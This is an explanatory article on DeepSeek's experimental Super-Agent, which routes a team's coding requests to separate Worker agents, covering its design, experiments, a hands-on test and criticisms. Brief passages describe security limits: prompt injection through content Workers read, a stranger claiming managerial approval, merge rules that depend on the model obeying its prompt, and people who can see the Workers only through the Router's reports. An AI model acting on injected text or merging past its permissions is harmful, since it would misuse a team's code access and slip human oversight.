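On 31 October 2026, the DeepSeek Harness team released Super-Agent, an experimental add-on that takes coding requests from a whole software team and gives each one to a separate agent. An ordinary Harness session does one job for one person. The code is on DeepSeek's GitHub account as dsh-superagent, under the MIT licence. Constantin reports in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (2026) that DeepSeek calls Super-Agent a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product".

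The team explained the design the same evening in a long article, *Super-agent设计探索* ("Exploring the design of a super-agent"). DeepSeek also runs its own version, which it uses to help develop DeepSeek Harness. The public code differs from that version and leaves out several ideas from the article, so a statement about one of the three may not be true of the others.

### The limit on how many agents a person can follow

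The Harness team observed that one person can usually follow only three to five active sessions. A developer who has one agent fixing a bug and another reviewing a colleague's code has to remember what information each agent has and pass it between them. Better models let each agent do harder work but don't help the developer follow more agents.

An agent loop works on one thing at a time, so a single long session would keep all the information together but couldn't handle jobs in parallel, and their details would get mixed up. Starting a new session for every message would allow parallel work, but each session would lack access to decisions made in the others, and several might answer the same person.

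Super-Agent therefore has two layers. A permanent session called the Router talks to people and assigns work to sessions called Workers, each with its own context. Cui Tianyi of DeepSeek explained on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that "super" here means "above", the opposite of "sub" in "subagent". *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, a hands-on test by Leiphone (雷峰网), includes his explanation.

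### From a chat message to a pull request

Suppose a tester writes in the team's chat that items with a blank name appear as an empty line in the sidebar. The example is invented, but the order of events follows the team's design:

1. Ordinary code checks which chat the message came from and who sent it. For each source, the team can choose to ignore everything, accept only explicit requests, or pass messages on for a closer look.
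2. A language model reads the remaining messages and compares them with policies that the team has written in plain language. In this team, one policy covers reports of bugs.
3. The Router starts a Worker, which subscribes to the thread, meaning that chain of messages.
4. The Worker reproduces the bug, repairs it and runs the tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review and merge into the project.
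5. A reviewer comments on the pull request that the sidebar should show "No name" instead of "Untitled". The Worker has subscribed to this thread too, so ordinary code delivers the comment straight to it.
6. The Worker reports the result to the Router, which answers in the original chat. A person decides whether to merge the change.

The prototype handles one GitHub repository and can also connect to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app. TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026) reports that each task gets its own working folder and a web page lists whatever needs a person's attention.

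Most messages in a team's chat have nothing to do with the agent, so calling a model for each one would be slow and expensive. The first step filters out most of these messages at almost no cost. Direct delivery in step 5 also saves work, because the Router has to decide only about messages that no Worker has subscribed to, though it can still see them all. A Worker can hand back a comment that goes beyond its task.

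Workers don't normally communicate with each other. Two Workers on the same pull request both receive its new comments and may notice that their work conflicts. But if they change the same function in separate pull requests, they might not find out until someone tries to merge both changes, unless they have subscribed to each other's threads or the Router detects the overlap.

In the team's experience, the Router's job is simple enough for a small, fast model. The Workers need the strongest model available because they write the code.

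### Acting without being asked

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that Super-Agent can watch developers' group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". But according to the project's own documents, which Constantin summarises, it can act only when someone asks or a team-written rule permits it.

Bloomberg's description fits the version DeepSeek runs internally, which has a policy for reproducing and repairing bugs silently. When someone mentions a bug in a chat, the agent investigates in the background, even if nobody has addressed the agent. If it can't reproduce the bug, or the repair is complicated, it stops without saying anything. If it finds a simple repair, it opens a pull request. The team gave permission in advance by writing the policy, so the internal version also follows the rule in the documents.

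The public prototype has more cautious defaults. It assesses messages that nobody addressed to it and records which ones it would have accepted, but doesn't act on them. *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an "auto" setting that lets it act, which teams should switch on only after reviewing those records. A team that installed the prototype because of Bloomberg's report would at first see it do nothing about a bug report that wasn't addressed to it.

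Explicit requests work in every mode, but only from people on the team's list, unless the team has opened a chat or part of GitHub to everyone in it. The software around the model enforces these rules, so a stranger can't gain permission by writing "the manager has approved this", even if the model treats the message as true.

The lists control who may start a task, but not what the Worker reads once it has begun, so prompt injection is still possible.

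The rules for merging are weaker because they depend on the model following its prompt. By default, the agent doesn't turn on automatic merging under its own account, so people merge the changes unless the prompt names another account to do it. A team that wants a firmer guarantee can set GitHub to block any merge that a person hasn't approved.

### How the Router finds old information

A Router that stays on for weeks can't keep every conversation in its context, so the design keeps a short version of each item there and leaves the full text outside, where the model can look it up. According to 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, every message, thread and Worker session has its own ID. When a new message arrives, the Router gets a short extract, such as the first 50 characters, and the IDs of closely related items. It may also get the messages just before and after, since the model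 will probably need them.

Suppose someone replies to the tester's message three weeks later and asks why the sidebar shows "No name". The Router looks up the thread and finds the ID of the Worker that handled it. The Worker's record contains the ID of the pull request, where the Router finds the answer in the reviewer's comment. With these three lookups, the Router doesn't need to keep the old conversation in its context.

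李 calls this chained recall. It depends on a link to follow, so if the same person asked in a new thread without mentioning the old message, the Router might have no ID to start from. The team claims only that the method reduces the loss of old information, and treats a shared memory for the whole system as an unsolved problem. The lack of shared memory also limits growth, because a busy team could divide the Router's work among several sessions, but each would have less information about what the others were doing.

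### Running in the cloud while the files stay on a computer

In the team's design, the agent loop runs in the cloud, so closing the user's laptop doesn't stop it. A database stores the state of each session, so the record of the work survives if the cloud machine restarts. Only a small background program, called a daemon, runs on the user's computer. When the model calls a tool to edit a local file, the loop sends the call to the daemon, which makes the edit and returns the result.

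*DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI* (钱, 张 and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks can continue while the user's computer is offline. This can only apply to steps that don't need that computer. In the version described in 钛媒体's *详解Super Agent*, the code and files stay on the original machine, so an agent can't edit them while that machine is off.

This design also stores the session's state off the user's device, whereas DeepSeek Harness keeps its session log on the device by default. A company would need to know who runs the database before connecting private code to it.

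A separate program called the watchdog checks on the agents. A normal monitor checks whether a program is still running, but a Worker can keep running without making progress, for example by repeating the same failing test 40 times. The watchdog also checks whether the task is progressing, and tries to repair it if not. It runs outside the agent because a stuck agent may not detect the problem itself.

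The team also describes a loop that starts a long job in the background and can take new instructions while the job runs. DeepSeek Harness already includes this feature, but it is off by default.

雷峰网 read the prototype's source code and compared it with the article:

| Part of the design | In the public prototype |
|---|---|
| Router, isolated Workers and two-stage filter | Included |
| Direct delivery of later messages to a Worker | Included |
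| Acting on messages nobody addressed to the agent | Off by default |
| Agent loop separated from the stored state | Missing |
| Permanent program on the user's computer | Missing |
| Watchdog that uses a model to judge progress | Missing |

The prototype can assign work to several agents, but it lacks most of what would keep them running reliably for weeks, so tests of it cover only the first half of the design.

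### The team's experiments

The Harness team simulated a workplace with about 300 messages, about 20 of them requests for work, and ran each set-up five times. Super-Agent finished half the tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95 percent within 15.7 minutes. A single session with a tool for starting subagents took 29.5 minutes to finish 95 percent.

However, 钱 and colleagues report that the single session didn't use its subagent tool in any of the five runs. Its neutral prompt presumably didn't tell it to delegate. The comparison was therefore between a system that worked on many tasks at once and an agent that did them all itself. Parallel work is faster when the tasks are independent. A sentence telling the main agent to give each request to a subagent might have closed much of the gap.

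The sample is also small. Twenty requests in five runs make about 100 tasks per set-up, so the 95th percentile depends on roughly the five slowest. A difference of 14 minutes is probably too large to be chance, but repeating the test could easily change either figure by a minute or two.

Another experiment measured the Router, which could hold everyone up because it makes its decisions in a single session. While it is busy with one message, others may arrive, and it reads all of these together in its next request to the model. If a request takes a fixed time $a$ and a small extra time $c$ for each message, the time per decision for a batch of $b$ messages is

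$$\frac{a+cb}{b}=\frac{a}{b}+c$$

which falls as the batch grows. In the experiment, batching cut this time from 6.4 to 1.6 seconds. If five messages arrive together and the Router takes them one by one at 6.4 seconds each, the last decision comes after 32 seconds. At 1.6 seconds per decision, the whole batch takes 8. Each sender still waits the full 8 seconds, so batching helps when the Router is busy and makes no difference when messages arrive singly.

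Batch size is limited by the context window and by how many messages the model can judge correctly at once. The reported figures cover only speed, but a Router that decides in 1.6 seconds and misses one request in ten would be worse than a slow one.

The team also switched off direct delivery, so later messages had to go through the Router again. The Router then made about 30 percent more decisions, and cached tokens rose from 23.23 million to 31.77 million. At V4.1-Flash's prices, the extra cached tokens would cost only 3 to 5 cents. The main advantage of direct delivery is therefore that the Router makes fewer decisions.

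The team acknowledges that none of these experiments assessed code quality. It also calls the workload synthetic and the environment simplified, and concedes that running several sessions uses more tokens.

### Five bugs in a restaurant's ordering system

For its test, 雷峰网 wrote a small restaurant ordering system with six modules and 12 tests, and planted several bugs in it. The Workers used V4-Pro and the Router used V4.1-Flash. Separate tests, which the Workers couldn't see, checked the repairs.

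The tester opened five GitHub issues within six seconds. Each mentioned the agent and described one bug, such as a stock count that could fall below zero or a dish search that failed if the capitalization didn't match. Three minutes later, no Worker had started and there was no error message.

The cause was a mistake in the prototype's timing. It checks GitHub for notifications once a minute and accepts only issues created since the start of the previous check, but GitHub's notification arrived about 20 seconds after the issue. For example, if someone opens an issue at 12:00:50 and the notification arrives at 12:01:12, the 12:01 check is too early to find it. The 12:02 check finds the notification but skips the issue because it was created before 12:01. The prototype would miss about a third of all issues this way. It missed these five together because they were opened only seconds apart.

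The tester then mentioned the agent again in a comment on each issue, just after a check had finished. This time five Workers started in parallel. The last reply saying a repair was ready to merge came 3 minutes 38 seconds after the last comment. All five repairs passed the hidden tests and broke none of the existing ones, and each changed only the file with the bug and its test file. The model calls cost 3.99 yuan, a little over 50 US cents.

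The Workers did well, but the jobs were easy. Each bug was in a different file, so the Workers had no conflicts to resolve, and the project was small enough for one person to read in an afternoon. Five successes also can't show how often the agents would fail on a large project.

The lost requests are more worrying because the prototype is meant to work quietly. Under its manual, the agent should "take as little human attention as possible", so it stays silent until it has a result, needs a decision or can't finish. People get used to the silence and may wait a long time before they suspect that it never received their request. An automatic receipt for every accepted task would take a little attention but make lost requests much easier to notice. In the second round the agent did confirm each task, the first about 83 seconds after the comments, so users can at least learn to look for a confirmation.

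Other users had already found the bug. One reported it on the day of the release, and another published a fix on 3 November that makes each check look back five minutes further and discards duplicates. 雷峰网 found no reply from DeepSeek under either post. The 雷峰网 page is dated 1 December, but the portal 网易 (NetEase) carried the same article by 11 November, so DeepSeek may have replied since.

雷峰网 also tried to change tasks while the agents were working on them. The prototype could take in a change, but it didn't reply or ask questions. The outlet concluded that the prototype had clear gaps in human intervention and permission control.

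### Criticisms and the team's answers

One criticism is that Super-Agent only rearranges known techniques. Filters, caches, watchdogs and batching are all standard in computer systems. The team agrees that Super-Agent contains no new theory, and presents its article as a discussion of engineering. Whether the combination works matters more to a developer than whether it is original, but headlines about a new architecture implied more originality than it has.

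The experiments measured how fast the system completed tasks, not code quality, so they can't show whether the system works, as the team concedes. DeepSeek's daily use of its internal version is some evidence of value, but the company has given no figures for how many of that version's pull requests its engineers accept or have to correct.

Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, warns of new demands on permissions, monitoring, code checks and the security of the systems that build and release software. An agent that serves a whole team needs access to the team's chats and code, so someone who misleads it can do more harm than someone who misleads an agent on one person's laptop. The enforced user lists address part of this concern. In its article, the team behind the prototype lists security and privacy as open questions, along with how people should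 intervene once the sessions are out of sight.

Review may be the harder problem for a project meant to save attention. If the agents open 20 pull requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, someone has to spend five hours a day reading code. With Super-Agent, that person wouldn't have to follow 20 sessions but would still have to decide whether the results are right. The policy of submitting only simple repairs helps because they are quicker to check.

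With the Router in place, people no longer see what the Workers are doing and have to rely on the Router's reports. 雷峰网 compares it to a minister who is a ruler's only source of news. People can also check the web page, but the five lost issues didn't appear there as tasks either.

### Running many agents with Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex could run several agents before Super-Agent appeared. The cloud version of Codex, which OpenAI launched in May 2025, could work on several tasks in parallel, each in its own isolated environment. In the same month, Anthropic made it possible to start Claude Code by mentioning it in a GitHub issue or pull request. In February 2026, Anthropic added agent teams, an experimental feature in which one Claude Code session coordinates several others.

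The Harness team distinguishes Super-Agent from agent teams by the kind of work each divides. An agent team usually splits one large job into connected parts, so the leading agent has to understand the details and keep the parts consistent. Super-Agent's Router hands out separate jobs and leaves the details to the Workers, which may start subagents or a team of their own. 钛媒体 uses this difference to defend the design against a recent Anthropic article that, by 钛媒体's summary, argues that a group of subagents is less efficient than a single agent. The defence is reasonable for five unrelated bugs but weaker for a new feature that affects the whole program, because its parts depend on one another whichever agent assigns them.

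The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds, because the team accepts that an agent team has the same two-layer design if its leader is prompted to talk to people, assign separate tasks and do none of the work itself. A Claude Code user could therefore imitate much of the Router with a few instructions. But a prompt alone wouldn't filter a team's messages before they reach a model, deliver later comments to the right Worker or enforce a list of approved users. Super-Agent's code for these jobs is probably the most useful part of the release for other developers, who can copy and change it freely.

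钛媒体 compares Super-Agent's ability to act unasked with that of a different Anthropic product, Claude Duet, which was still in preview at the start of November. Duet reads a user's email and calendar, prepares a morning briefing and checks for new business every few hours. It can draft a reply on its own, but needs approval before it sends a message, pays for something, signs a document or deletes anything. Super-Agent instead gets its permission in advance from a team's written rules, and whoever merges the code does the final check. That works for code because a pull request changes nothing in the main project until someone accepts it, whereas an email can't be taken back once sent.
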